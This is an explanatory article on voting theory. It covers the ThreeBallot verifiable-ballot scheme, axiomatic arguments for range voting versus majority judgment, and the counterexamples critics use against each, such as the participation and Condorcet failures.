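In September 2006, Rivest, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced ThreeBallot, a scheme that would let voters check the count using only paper. Smith (2006) reports in *Rivest's 3ballot scheme for verifiable secret ballot elections (summary)* that Rivest designed it for plurality voting, but that this version allowed vote-buying. Smith pointed out that it worked for approval and range voting, and by November the two had agreed to write a paper together. Rivest and Smith (2007) presented the result, *Three Voting Protocols*, at a conference on voting technology on 6 August 2007.

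Voters need some proof that officials counted their ballots, but any proof of how they voted would allow them to sell their votes. Under ThreeBallot, each voter fills in three slips, each with its own identification number. A machine checks the slips, and the voter secretly chooses one for it to copy as a receipt. All three originals go into the ballot box. After the election, officials publish every slip online. Voters can then look up the number on their receipt and complain if the slip is missing or different.

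For range voting on a scale from 0 to *R*, the voter writes a number from 0 to *R* for each candidate on each slip. A candidate's three numbers must add up to at least *R* and at most 2*R*, and the candidate's score is the sum minus *R*. Rivest and Smith give an example with *R* = 9:

| | Slip 1 | Slip 2 | Slip 3 | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerxes | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Yu | 5 | 9 | 4 | 18 | 9 |
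| Zippy | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

This voter gives Yu the top score and Xerxes the bottom one. If the voter takes home a copy of the first slip, the receipt shows 9 for Xerxes, 5 for Yu and 4 for Zippy.

The limits on the sum let a voter put any number on one slip and still give the candidate any score from 0 to *R* by choosing the numbers on the other two. A voter who is bribed to bring back a slip with a 9 for Xerxes can do so and still give Xerxes a score of 0. Every voter adds the same *R* extra points to every candidate, so with *n* voters, anyone can find a candidate's true total by adding up the published numbers and subtracting *nR*.

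Officials who wanted to alter slips wouldn't know which third of them had copies. If they changed 6% of the slips, 50 voters checking their receipts would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one change, however large the electorate.

A vote buyer could still tell a voter to fill in three slips with unusual patterns, and then look for all three on the website. Rivest and Smith's defence is to keep ballots so short that every pattern is likely to turn up many times anyway. Grade ballots are easier to shorten than rankings, because a voter's score for one candidate doesn't limit the score for another. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 33 presidential candidates in 2006, so a slip with single-digit scores for all of them would allow 10<sup>33</sup> patterns, but officials can instead print a separate slip for each candidate, with only ten possible entries. They can't split up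 a ranking this way, because putting one candidate first means that nobody else can be first. Longer scales would let a voter use an unusual number as a signature, so Rivest and Smith insist on single digits.

ThreeBallot suits range voting because the total can still be calculated after the slips are separated, but the median can't always be recovered. Suppose three voters grade a candidate from 0 to 9, and the nine published numbers are one 0, four 3s and four 6s. The voters may have written (3, 3, 3), (0, 3, 6) and (6, 6, 6), which makes their scores 0, 0 and 9. Or they may have written (0, 6, 6), (3, 3, 6) and (3, 3, 6), which makes all three scores 3. The total is 9 in both cases, but the median is 0 in the first and 3 in the second. ThreeBallot therefore can't be used for majority judgment, except with a two-grade scale.

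The paper's other two schemes work with any voting method, so majority judgment elections could use them too. In VAV, short for "Vote/Anti-Vote/Vote", the voter again fills in three slips. One is an anti-vote that cancels one of the others, and the remaining slip is the real vote. In Twin, each voter fills in a single ballot and takes home a copy of a ballot that some earlier voter cast. The copy can't prove how its holder voted, but the holder can use it to check that officials published that earlier ballot correctly.

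Rivest and Smith describe their proposals as more "academic" than "practical", although they consider Twin close to being practical. ThreeBallot triples the number of slips that poll workers handle, and a small field study had already found that voters had trouble with it. A rigged checking machine could also let some voters hand in sums outside the permitted range, and nobody could detect this once the slips were mixed. The schemes also require people to vote in person. In 2000, Smith suggested voting by telephone or over the internet to save people the trip, but he and Rivest later opposed both because voters at home have no guaranteed privacy.

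### How Dubois combined the proposals

François Dubois, a mathematician in Paris, treats the two methods as one in his 2009 paper on voting and quantum mechanics. He credits "range voting" to Balinski and Laraki and, independently, to Smith. For Smith, he cites two texts from 2007, one by Smith alone and the paper with Rivest. He then describes only majority judgment, under the heading "Range Voting (ii): majority ranking".

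Dubois's text and citations together give the impression that two pairs of authors invented the same median method in the same year. Dubois names only Smith as the second inventor, and cites a paper Smith wrote with Rivest. But that paper defines the winner under range voting as the candidate with the greatest total score, and offers no new rule for choosing a winner. Dubois also cites only texts from 2007, which leaves out Smith's original paper, written more than six years before Balinski and Laraki's.

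He is right that both proposals use grades, which is the point that matters most to his argument. His quantum model describes how a voter arrives at a grade for a candidate, before anyone counts the ballots, so it would apply equally well if the count used totals.

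## Theorems about averaging grades and taking their median

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one collective ranking. Balinski and Laraki state it with three conditions. If every voter prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A ahead of B. No single voter may dictate the result. The third condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the collective order of A and B to depend only on how voters order those two. Arrow proved that no rule meets all three for every possible set of rankings.

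The Borda count, for example, fails independence. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. If the two voters switch to B, A, C, then A wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

### The assumption that grade ballots drop

A simplified version of the theorem in Balinski and Laraki's 2017 paper shows the source of the problem. Its conditions are stronger than Arrow's, which makes it easier to prove. The voting rule must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, respond to extra support, and produce a ranking without cycles. It must also keep A and B in the same order when other candidates join or leave the race, so it has to rank them as if nobody else were running.

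K. O. May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets certain conditions when voters rank two candidates. If A and B have equally many supporters, they must tie, because favouring either would be unfair, and one more supporter for either must break the tie. But with three or more candidates, majority rule can produce cycles, as Condorcet's paradox shows, so no rule satisfies all the conditions.

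Arrow's theorem assumes that voters rank the candidates. Balinski and Laraki assume instead that voters grade them, keep the other conditions, and find that infinitely many rules satisfy those conditions. Suppose three voters grade (A, B, C) as (10, 9, 0), (0, 10, 6) and (6, 0, 10). Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. The grades total 16 for A, 19 for B and 16 for C, and totals can't form a cycle. Removing C would leave the other two totals unchanged.

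But the rule no longer has to follow the majority when there are two candidates. Here B has a higher total than A, although two of the three voters prefer A. People disagree about whether this is a fault.

### Five axioms that both rules satisfy

Balinski and Laraki's 2007 theory starts with methods that turn the voters' grades into one final grade for each candidate. It lays down five axioms:

1. Neutrality: swapping the candidates' names swaps their final grades and changes nothing else.
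2. Anonymity: it doesn't matter which voter gave which grade.
3. Unanimity: if every voter gives a candidate the same grade, that is the final grade.
4. Monotonicity: raising some of a candidate's grades never lowers the final grade, and raising all of them raises it.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: a candidate's final grade depends only on the grades that this candidate received.

Their possibility theorem describes every method that meets the conditions. Independence means a candidate's result depends only on that candidate's own grades, and neutrality means the method treats every candidate's grades the same way. The method therefore applies a single function *f* to each candidate's list of grades, and *f* must be anonymous, unanimous and monotonic.

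The average meets the conditions because the order of the grades doesn't affect it, the average of five 7s is 7, and raising any grade raises it. The median meets them too. Raising one grade may leave the median unchanged but can't lower it. Raising all the grades must raise it, because every grade that was at or above the old median is now strictly above it.

The axioms exclude some methods, such as taking the most common grade. A candidate with grades of 5, 5, 3, 2 and 1 would have a final grade of 5, but if the last two voters raised their grades to 3, the final grade would drop to 3. Many functions still satisfy the axioms, including the highest grade and the lowest. *Deepest Voting* (2021) treats the mean and the majority-grade as members of one broad family of grading methods. Choosing between them takes further axioms.

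Balinski and Laraki then let grades be any number from 0 to some maximum *R*, and add the technical requirement that small changes in the voters' grades cause only small changes in the final grade. The average and the median both meet this requirement too.

### What relabelling the scale rules out

Suppose three jurors give a candidate grades of 0, 5 and 10. The average and the median are both 5. Now the organisers renumber the scale without changing the order of the grades, so that 0 stays 0, 5 becomes 2.5 and 10 stays 10. The median becomes 2.5, which is the new number for the old final grade, but the average becomes about 4.2.

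Balinski and Laraki call a function language-consistent if it always behaves as the median does here. For every continuous, increasing relabelling φ, it must satisfy

*f*(φ(*r*<sub>1</sub>), …, φ(*r*<sub>n</sub>)) = φ(*f*(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>n</sub>)).

They prove that only the order functions pass. These are the rules that take the *k*-th highest grade for some fixed *k*. To see why, suppose the final grade fell between two grades on the ballots without matching any. A relabelling could then move the final grade while leaving every grade on the ballots unchanged. The right side of the equation would change but the left side would not, so the final grade must be one that some voter gave.

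The rule must also pick the grade at the same position in the ranking every time. A relabelling can turn any list of different grades into any other such list of the same length, as long as neither list contains the highest or lowest grade on the scale. So if the rule picks the third-highest grade from one of these lists, it must pick the third-highest from every other one of that length. Continuity extends this to lists with repeated or extreme grades.

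Other conditions lead to the same family. One requires the final grade to be among the grades that voters gave. Another requires the final grade to stay the same when a voter changes their grade to one closer to it, since the change only adds support for the final grade. An average would change in this case. The order functions are also the only rules that are strategy-proof-in-grading.

These conditions don't single out the median. Using each candidate's lowest grade, or the second highest, satisfies them all just as well. The same holds for complete rankings. Balinski and Laraki (2017) note that a monotonic ranking method gives the same ranking under every relabelling of the grades only if it compares candidates by one order function, breaks ties with a second, then a third, and so on. Majority judgment starts with the middle grade and works outwards. Leximin, another such rule, starts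 with the lowest grade and works upwards, so it gives priority to the most dissatisfied voter.

### What singles out the middle grade

If a majority of voters give a candidate the same grade, it seems natural for that to be the final grade. When three of five voters give a 4 and the other two give a 0, the average is 2.4 and the lowest grade is 0. Only the median is certain to be 4 whatever the other two voters give.

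Balinski and Laraki prove that with an odd number of voters, the median is the only function satisfying their axioms that always returns the grade a majority gives, when there is one. The proof starts with any list of grades with median *r* and raises every grade below *r* to *r*. A majority now gives *r*, so the final grade is *r*. Raising grades can't have lowered the result, so the original final grade was at most *r*. Lowering every grade above *r* to *r* instead shows in the same way that it was at least *r*.

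With an even number of voters, the argument allows the final grade to be any value from the lower middle grade to the upper one. Adding another axiom makes it the lower of the two. Under this axiom, if all of one candidate's grades lie strictly between another's two middle grades, the first candidate should receive the higher final grade, as a reward for consensus.

Another theorem is that the median minimizes total discontent, the sum of the distances between the voters' grades and the final grade. Suppose the grades are 9, 8, 7, 1 and 0, and distance is the ordinary difference between two grades. The median of 7 gives a total of 2 + 1 + 0 + 6 + 7 = 16, while the average of 5 gives 4 + 3 + 2 + 4 + 5 = 18. No other final grade can give a lower total than the median, because moving away from the median takes the final grade further from at least half the voters' grades.

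This result holds even if the steps on the scale are unequal. A move from 98 to 99 may count five times as much as one from 75 to 76, as long as it does for every voter. But the result assumes that distances add up along the scale, so that the distance from 0 to 2 equals the distance from 0 to 1 plus the distance from 1 to 2. Squared distances don't add up this way, since 4 is more than 1 + 1, and their sum is smallest at the average. In the example, the squares sum to 90 at the median and 70 at the average. If voters' dissatisfaction grows faster than the distance between their grade and the final grade, the theorem no longer supports the median.

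### Theorems about the majority-ranking

Candidates with equal medians need a tie-break, and Balinski and Laraki also have a theorem that singles out theirs using three conditions for ranking two candidates. A higher grade must never hurt the candidate who receives it. The rule must reward consensus. It must also be decisive for the centre, meaning that it first sets aside each candidate's highest and lowest grades and ranks the two on the rest, using the discarded grades only if that comparison is a tie.

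Applying the last condition repeatedly removes the outer grades until only one or two remain for each candidate, so any comparison must start in the middle and move outwards, as the majority-ranking does. This makes the theorem less of an independent argument than it may seem. Anyone who thinks a voter's strong objection should count as much as a lukewarm grade will reject the condition about the centre.

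Two candidates, A and B, are polarized if, whenever one voter grades A higher than another does, the first voter grades B no higher than the second. Balinski and Laraki argue that consensus is impossible in such a contest and that majority rule makes most sense. In 2017 they proved that any rule that satisfies their conditions for grade ballots and agrees with majority rule on every polarized pair must be the majority-gauge, the form of majority judgment for large electorates. The theorem leaves ties aside and assumes enough grades for voters to express all their preferences.

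The proof uses the fact that these rules depend only on how many of each grade a candidate received, so rearranging who gave which grade can't change the result. One can therefore rearrange any two candidates' grades into a polarized pattern, matching the best grades of one with the worst grades of the other. The majority-rule result for that pattern determines the order of the two candidates for every other arrangement.

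Balinski and Laraki illustrate this with Marine Le Pen and the far-left candidate Philippe Poutou in the 2012 French poll. In the polarized arrangement of their grades, 47.63% of voters grade Poutou higher and 46.14% grade Le Pen higher, so majority rule and majority judgment both put Poutou ahead. Range voting, with 6 points for the top grade and 0 for the bottom one, puts Le Pen ahead with 172.75 points per 100 voters to Poutou's 101.80.

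But this arrangement is hypothetical. In the same paper's joint table of grades, about 42% of the actual ballots graded Le Pen above Poutou and about 30% graded Poutou above Le Pen. Majority judgment thus ranks Poutou ahead even though most voters who graded the two differently preferred Le Pen. The theorem guarantees agreement with the majority only for polarized pairs, and Balinski and Laraki say that completely polarized pairs are rare.

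### Why separability leads to a sum

The theorems in favour of adding grades often start from voters who are indifferent between two candidates. Macé (2015), in *Voting with Evaluations*, gives an example with three voters:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Good | Very Good |
| Voter 2 | Poor | Very Poor |
| Voter 3 | Same grade as B | Same grade as A |

Under majority judgment, Voter 3 can decide the election without expressing any preference between the candidates. If Voter 3 gives both candidates Excellent, A's median is Good and B's is Very Good, so B wins. If Voter 3 gives both the lowest grade, To Reject, A's median is Poor and B's is Very Poor, so A wins.

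Macé's separability axiom requires that if a voter gives two candidates the same grade, the level of that grade must not affect their order. Macé considers rules that compare candidates by their lists of grades, with grades between 0 and 1 and at least three voters. He proves that any such rule satisfying separability and three milder conditions must rank candidates by adding up some function of their grades. The three conditions are that the rule treats voters equally, favours a candidate with higher grades from some voters and lower grades from none, and does not jump suddenly when grades change slightly.

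Separability makes it possible to compare the sizes of steps on the grading scale. The grade 0 gets the value 0, and the grade 1 gets the value 1. The value ½ goes to the grade *x* for which a candidate graded *x* by two voters ties with a candidate graded 0 by one of them and 1 by the other. By separability, the other voters don't affect this tie as long as each gives both candidates the same grade. Repeating the search between 0 and *x*, and between *x* and 1, finds the grades worth ¼ and ¾. Continuing in this way gives every grade a value, and the candidate with the highest sum of values wins.

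Those values need not equal the grades. A rule that adds up the squares of the grades also satisfies separability, but it makes *x* about 0.71. Macé needs two more axioms to reach range voting. The first requires tied candidates to remain tied when all their grades shrink by the same factor. The second requires them to remain tied when the scale is reversed, so that a grade of 0.8 becomes 0.2. Adding squares satisfies the first axiom but not the second. Grades of 0.6 and 0.8 tie with grades of 0 and 1, since both pairs' squares add up to 1. Reversing the scale turns the first pair into 0.4 and 0.2, whose squares add up to 0.2, while the second pair's squares still add up to 1.

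For short scales, including scales made of words, Macé derives evaluative voting from a compensation axiom. If one voter raises a candidate's grade by one step and another lowers it by one step, the candidate's standing must stay the same. Such trades can turn any list of grades into any other with the same total number of steps, so only the total can matter. The only other requirement is that a candidate benefits from higher grades.

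This theorem is simple because its axiom already contains most of the conclusion. Under the axiom, a move from Poor to Fair exactly offsets a move from Excellent to Very Good, which critics of adding grades deny. Separability provides a more independent argument for a sum, but on finite scales with four or more grades it doesn't guarantee one, even when combined with equal treatment of voters and a guaranteed benefit from higher grades. Macé describes a rule for two voters and four grades that satisfies all three conditions, but no set of point values can reproduce its ranking.

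### Other routes to addition

Marcus Pivato derives range voting using a key axiom called reinforcement, which requires that if two separate groups of voters each choose the same winners, the two groups together choose them too. In *Variable-population voting rules*, Pivato (2011) shows that a rule that treats candidates neutrally in a suitable sense satisfies reinforcement if and only if it adds up scores.

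Reinforcement requires that if a voting rule ranks A above B in each of two groups of voters, it can't rank B above A when the groups are combined. For this to hold however the groups are made up, each ballot must contribute a fixed amount to the comparison between A and B, regardless of the other ballots. Majority judgment fails reinforcement because a grade's effect on the median depends on the other grades.

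Reinforcement leads to scores, but it doesn't single out range voting, because plurality voting and the Borda count also add up scores. *Formal utilitarianism and range voting* (Pivato 2014) therefore uses further axioms, which *Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting*, a page on Smith's website, explains in plain terms. "Overwhelming majority" means that if enough copies of one group of voters join the electorate, that group's choice prevails, and the remaining voters at most break ties. A ban on "minority overrides" means that a single voter must not always be able to change the outcome, as someone could by writing down an enormous number. Range voting is the most expressive rule that meets these conditions. One rule is at least as expressive as another if it allows every ballot the other allows and gives the same results when voters use only those ballots. Macé points out that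 Pivato's theorem doesn't distinguish range voting from rules that convert the grades into other values before adding them.

Zhao (2021), in *An Axiomatization of Range Voting with Qualitative Judgement*, uses grades from 0 to 1 and treats 0.5 as neutral. The key axiom is that if two equally large groups have final grades that add up to 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1, their combined grade must be 0.5. The lower median violates this axiom, since two voters who give 0.9 and 0.1 would produce a final grade of 0.1.

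Zhao first extends this to any two voters. If they give 0.3 and 0.5, adding 0.1 to both makes the grades 0.4 and 0.6, which must combine to 0.5. Under a further axiom, shifting every grade by the same amount leaves the order of the candidates unchanged, so the original pair must combine to 0.4. Zhao then builds up to larger groups and shows that their grades always combine to the average. As with Macé's compensation axiom, the argument works only if equal distances on the scale mean the same thing.

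In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens measure how strongly people prefer one outcome to another from their choices between lotteries, rather than from grades on a ballot. Suppose a voter likes A best and C least, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, then B is worth 0.8. Relative utilitarianism puts every voter's utilities on this scale from 0 to 1 and adds them up.

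Lotteries also help to explain why grades are added. Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if each person and society as a whole rank lotteries by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Dhillon and Mertens use weakened versions of Arrow's axioms to show that the gap between the best and worst options must count equally for every voter. Their main change is to weaken independence so that the collective ranking can depend on how strongly people feel.

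Dhillon and Mertens accept that full independence of irrelevant alternatives must be given up, because other options are relevant to comparing the strength of people's preferences. To say that one person prefers A to B more strongly than another person prefers B to A, one has to know how both of them compare A and B with other options.

### When a loser's withdrawal changes the winner

Voters who stretch their grades to fill the scale, as in Smith's model, behave much like the voters in Dhillon and Mertens's theory. Take five such voters on a scale from 0 to 10, with the same rankings as in the Borda example:

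| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters, each | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Two voters, each | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Total** | **30** | **44** | **10** |

B wins by 44 to 30. Now C, who came last, withdraws. The first three voters no longer have anyone worse than B, so they regrade B to 0:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Three voters, each | 10 | 0 |
| Two voters, each | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **30** | **20** |

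A wins, although no voter has changed their mind about any candidate. Range voting still satisfies the independence axiom, because the axiom requires the same order only if the grades stay the same, and voters can change their grades.

Majority judgment elects A both times in this example, but it has the same weakness. Suppose one of the first three voters likes C best and grades A, B and C at 6, 0 and 10. The medians are then 6 for A, 8 for B and 5 for C, so B wins, as it does under range voting. If C withdraws and everyone stretches their grades again, the medians become 10 for A and 0 for B, and A wins under both rules.

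When only two candidates are left, every stretched ballot gives one candidate a 10 and the other a 0. Both rules therefore become majority rule, and the proof of Arrow's theorem applies again. If voters' preferences form a cycle, each candidate loses to one of the others when the third drops out.

Balinski and Laraki acknowledge that the Arrow paradox "cannot be avoided" if voters change their grades when candidates enter or leave. They answer that a common language must be absolute. "Good" should describe how good a president someone would be, whoever else is running, so the three voters who gave B an 8 should still give B an 8 after C withdraws. B would then win by 44 to 30 again.

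Balinski and Laraki use the French presidential election of 2002 to show how a grade differs from relative satisfaction. Left-wing voters would have hated to see the conservative Jacques Chirac beat the socialist Lionel Jospin, but were delighted when he beat the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen in the runoff. Balinski and Laraki think these voters would most likely have graded Chirac Fair or Poor against either opponent. This guess about voters is plausible, but no theorem can establish it. Range voting would also need grades to stay the same when the opponent changes, and a scale from 0 to 100 without defined meanings gives voters less reason to keep them fixed.

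Balinski and Laraki also consider voters who have no common language. Each voter's scale can then be relabelled separately, so only the order of that voter's grades carries meaning. A sound method should therefore never reverse its comparison of two candidates just because voters use different labels. Balinski and Laraki prove that no method satisfying their axioms meets this requirement, and they call the result "Arrow's Impossibility".

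The problem arises with only two voters. Suppose they grade A at 6 and 4, and B at 4 and 6. The candidates have the same grades, so they tie. Relabelling each voter's scale separately can change A's grades to 9 and 8 and B's to 4 and 9, without changing which candidate either voter prefers. A different relabelling gives A 5 and 3 and B 4 and 9. The candidates must still tie both times, so (9, 8) and (5, 3) each tie with (4, 9), and therefore with each other. But monotonicity requires (9, 8) to produce a higher final grade than (5, 3), because 9 and 8 are both higher than 5 and 3.

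Real voters probably only partly share a grading scale. In *Grading in Groups*, the philosopher Michael Morreau studies juries and panels whose members may have different thresholds for the same grade. When everyone is known to have the same thresholds, the combined grades can sometimes be relied on to reflect the group's opinion. Otherwise they often can't, and under certain conditions Arrow's theorem implies that they don't reliably reflect any collective judgment of which options are better or worse.

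## Counterexamples and the dispute over majority rule

Theorems describe what a voting rule does in every election. Critics often argue instead from a single election in which a rule gives an odd result. Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, reviews 17 methods and finds that every one of them has such cases. Six criteria bring out the main differences between the grade rules and their rivals:

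- Majority: if more than half the voters put the same candidate above all the others, that candidate wins.
- Condorcet: the Condorcet winner wins whenever there is one.
- Participation: voters who turn out and vote honestly never get a worse winner than if they had stayed at home.
- Merged districts: as in Pivato's reinforcement axiom, a candidate who wins in each of two districts also wins the combined count.
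- Monotonicity: moving a candidate up on some ballots never makes that candidate lose.
- Identical candidates: if a near-copy of a candidate enters the race, the only possible change is that the copy wins instead of the original.

| | Majority | Condorcet | Participation | Merged districts | Monotonicity | Identical candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
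| Majority judgment | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval voting | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plurality voting | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instant-runoff voting | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Borda count | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Condorcet methods | Yes | Yes | No | No | Some | Some |

"Some" means the answer depends on which fallback the Condorcet method uses when there is a cycle. In the last column, approval voting and the two grade rules pass only if voters keep their other marks the same when the copy enters.

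In the earlier example, where three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, the Borda count fails three criteria. B wins, although A is both the majority's first choice and the Condorcet winner. C resembles a weaker copy of B, since every voter ranks C directly below B, yet A would win by 3 to 2 if C withdrew.

Under instant-runoff voting, a candidate can lose by gaining support. Suppose six of 17 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, four rank them B, C, A, and five rank them C, A, B. C drops out first, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the two B, A, C voters move A up to first place, B drops out instead and C beats A by 9 to 8.

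The method can also fail to elect a Condorcet winner, as in the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. The Democrat would have beaten every rival head to head but was eliminated before the final count between the Republican and the Progressive (Darlington, 2018, *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*).

Range voting passes two more criteria than majority judgment, but this count doesn't account for how serious or common each failure is. Felsenthal prefers two Condorcet methods, Copeland's and Kemeny's. Kemeny's method chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise judgments. Both methods fail the participation and merged-districts criteria.

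### When turning out helps the other candidate

Suppose three voters grade A and B, and then two more arrive, who each give A a 1 and B a 0:

| | A's grades | B's grades | Majority judgment | Range voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three voters | 5, 3, 0 | 5, 2, 2 | A wins, 3 to 2 | B wins, 9 to 8 |
| All five voters | 5, 3, 1, 1, 0 | 5, 2, 2, 0, 0 | B wins, 2 to 1 | A wins, 10 to 9 |

Both newcomers prefer A, but under majority judgment their votes elect B, and A would have won if they had stayed at home. Because they give both candidates low grades, they move each median one place down the list. A's median falls from 3 to 1, while B's stays at 2 because the next grade down is also 2. The gaps between the other voters' grades decide the result, and the newcomers' preference for A has no effect. One newcomer would be enough to elect B, because with four voters the lower middle grade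 is 1 for A and 2 for B.

This can't happen when the rule adds up the grades. Each ballot changes A's lead over B by the difference between its two grades, so a voter who gives A a 1 and B a 0 adds one point to A's lead. The same holds for any number of candidates. If an extra ballot changes the winner from X to Y, Y must have gained on X, so the voter must have graded Y higher. It also can't happen with averages, as long as every voter grades every candidate. But if the count leaves out blanks, a voter who gives A a 6 and skips B can pull down A's average of 8 without affecting B's.

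The same five ballots show how majority judgment can fail when districts merge. If the first three voters live in one district and the other two in another, A wins both districts, with median grades of 3 to 2 and 1 to 0, but B wins the combined count.

Voters who like both candidates can cause the same problem. In an example from Darlington, four voters give A grades of 1, 2, 5 and 6, and B grades of 1, 3, 4 and 6. With an even number of voters, the median is the lower of the two middle grades, so B leads by 3 to 2. A fifth voter then gives B a 6 and A a 5. This raises A's median to 5 but B's only to 4, so A wins.

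Kemm (2023), in *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections*, imagines 21 pupils choosing between a high ropes course and a zoo on a scale of "Cool!", "Nice", "Ok" and "Help, no!". All but one prefer the ropes course, but the zoo wins. This happens if ten eager pupils grade the ropes course "Cool!" and the zoo "Nice", ten reluctant ones grade the ropes course "Ok" and the zoo "Help, no!", and the last pupil grades the ropes course "Ok" and the zoo "Nice". The ropes course then has a median of "Ok" and the zoo a median of "Nice". If one eager pupil had not voted, the lower of the zoo's two middle grades would have been "Help, no!", and the ropes course would have won.

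Balinski and Laraki reply that under every Condorcet method, too, voters can get a worse result by turning out, as Hervé Moulin proved in 1988. But majority judgment can fail in this way with just two candidates, while Moulin's proof requires at least four, and Condorcet methods fail in this way only when there is a cycle.

Balinski and Laraki also consider the problem too rare to matter, and less likely than a tie under majority rule. This may be true of a single voter in a large electorate, but groups of voters can cause it too. In the 2012 French poll, Hollande beat Bayrou with 332 grades above Good and 319 below it. If 14 more people had taken part, all grading Hollande Poor and Bayrou To Reject, the largest dissenting group would have been the 333 who graded Hollande below Good. Bayrou would then have won because of 14 voters who preferred Hollande.

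One remedy is to use only three grades: positive, neutral and negative. Kemm explains that majority judgment then amounts to giving each candidate a score. If a candidate has more positive grades than negative ones, the score is the number of positive grades. Otherwise, it is minus the number of negative grades. A voter who grades A above B must give A a positive grade, B a negative one, or both. This can't lower A's score or raise B's, so voting can't hurt A against B. But three grades let voters make fewer distinctions between candidates, and Balinski and Laraki think political elections need at least five.

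### How 98 of 99 voters can lose

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *The Majority Judgement voting procedure*, were among the first critics of majority judgment. They and later critics objected mainly to the turnout problem and to the fact that a Condorcet winner can lose. Darlington (2017), in *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential*, takes the second objection to an extreme. In this election between two candidates, the grades run from 1 to 6:

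| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 49 voters, each | 6 | 5 |
| 1 voter | 3 | 4 |
| 49 voters, each | 2 | 1 |
| **Median** | **3** | **4** |

B wins, although 98 of the 99 voters prefer A. Each of those 98 voters grades both candidates on the same side of the medians. If they all swapped their two grades, so that they preferred B, the medians would still be 3 and 4.

Darlington's example for range voting uses a scale from 0 to 99. Of 99 voters, 98 grade A one point above B, and the other gives A 0 and B 99. The first 98 voters give A a 98-point lead, but the last voter's grades favor B by 99 points, so B wins by one point.

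Range voting would elect A in the first election, by 395 to 298. Majority judgment would elect A in the second if, say, the 98 voters all gave A a 60 and B a 59. The first failure occurs because medians may not reflect a preference shared by almost everyone, and the second because one large difference can outweigh many small ones in a sum.

If the ballots are honest, someone who shares Smith's aim of maximizing total utility can defend the range voting result, because 98 people lose very little and one gains a great deal. The same argument can't defend the majority judgment result, because all 99 voters there prefer one candidate to the other by just one step. Balinski and Laraki's principle still supports B, since 50 voters think B deserves at least a 4 and only 49 think so of A. The principle relies on the majority's opinion of each candidate separately, which can conflict with the majority's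 preference between them.

Balinski and Laraki dismiss such near-unanimous reversals as artificial. Darlington answers that even a very rare one would be troubling, and that such reversals become more likely if some voters mostly use the top of the scale and others the bottom. Milder conflicts have occurred on real ballots, such as the one over Poutou and Le Pen in the 2012 poll. The Paris-Dauphine jury also ranked student X above student Y, although three jurors had graded Y higher and only two had graded X higher.

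Balinski and Laraki also argue that approval voting has the same fault. In their example, four of nine voters think well of X and even better of Y, and four think poorly of Y and even worse of X. The ninth finds X slightly above average and Y slightly below. If voters approve every candidate they consider above average, X wins 5 to 4, though eight of the nine prefer Y.

Darlington replies that approving both of two candidates has no effect, so voters would approve only the one they preferred, and Y would win. Even if voters approved both, approval ballots wouldn't show that eight of them preferred Y, whereas majority judgment ballots show such preferences but they are not used in the count. Darlington compares Balinski and Laraki's argument to excusing a fault in a luxury car because a budget model has it too.

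### Can majority rule fail with two candidates?

Majority rule between two candidates has strong arguments in its favor. It satisfies May's conditions, and a voter has no reason to misreport a preference. Condorcet's jury theorem also shows that if one of two answers is correct, and each voter independently has a better than even chance of choosing it, a large majority is almost certain to be right. Balinski and Laraki accept this argument for a jury deciding whether a defendant is guilty, but say that most elections have no correct answer.

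Their main objection is that majority rule ignores how highly voters grade each candidate. A small case with grades of 0, 1 and 2 shows what can happen:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 voters, each | 2 | 1 |
| 2 voters, each | 1 | 0 |
| 3 voters, each | 0 | 2 |

A wins under majority rule by 4 to 3. But three voters give B a 2 and only two give A one, and five voters give B at least a 1, compared with four for A. In Balinski and Laraki's terms, B's grades dominate A's, because B has at least as many grades as A at or above every level and more at some level. They call A's victory a "domination paradox". Majority judgment elects B, and so does range voting, by 8 to 6. B would have the higher total whatever points the grades were worth, as long as a better grade earned more.

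This argument doesn't assume equal steps between grades, but it does assume that one voter's 2 is worth as much as another's. Without that assumption, the table shows only that four people prefer A and three prefer B. Darlington also rejects the idea that strong preferences should count for more. He thinks majority rule treats supporters equally because someone who loves A and loathes B helps A no more than someone who slightly prefers A.

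Balinski and Laraki illustrate the paradox with Hollande's and Sarkozy's grades in the 2012 poll. Hollande's grades dominate Sarkozy's, but the same grades could come from an electorate in which 59.57% prefer Sarkozy and 26.19% prefer Hollande. The paradox did not occur on the actual ballots, where about 47% graded Hollande higher and about 40% graded Sarkozy higher, so Hollande was ahead by both majority rule and grades. He also won the real runoff, by 51.6% to 48.4%.

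A real vote in 2015 came closer. Sixteen members of the doctoral council at Université Paris-Dauphine graded three candidates for a fellowship A, B or C. The mathematician's six As, four Bs and six Cs dominated the computer scientist's five, three and eight. But seven members graded the mathematician higher, seven graded the computer scientist higher and two graded them equally, so majority rule produced a tie.

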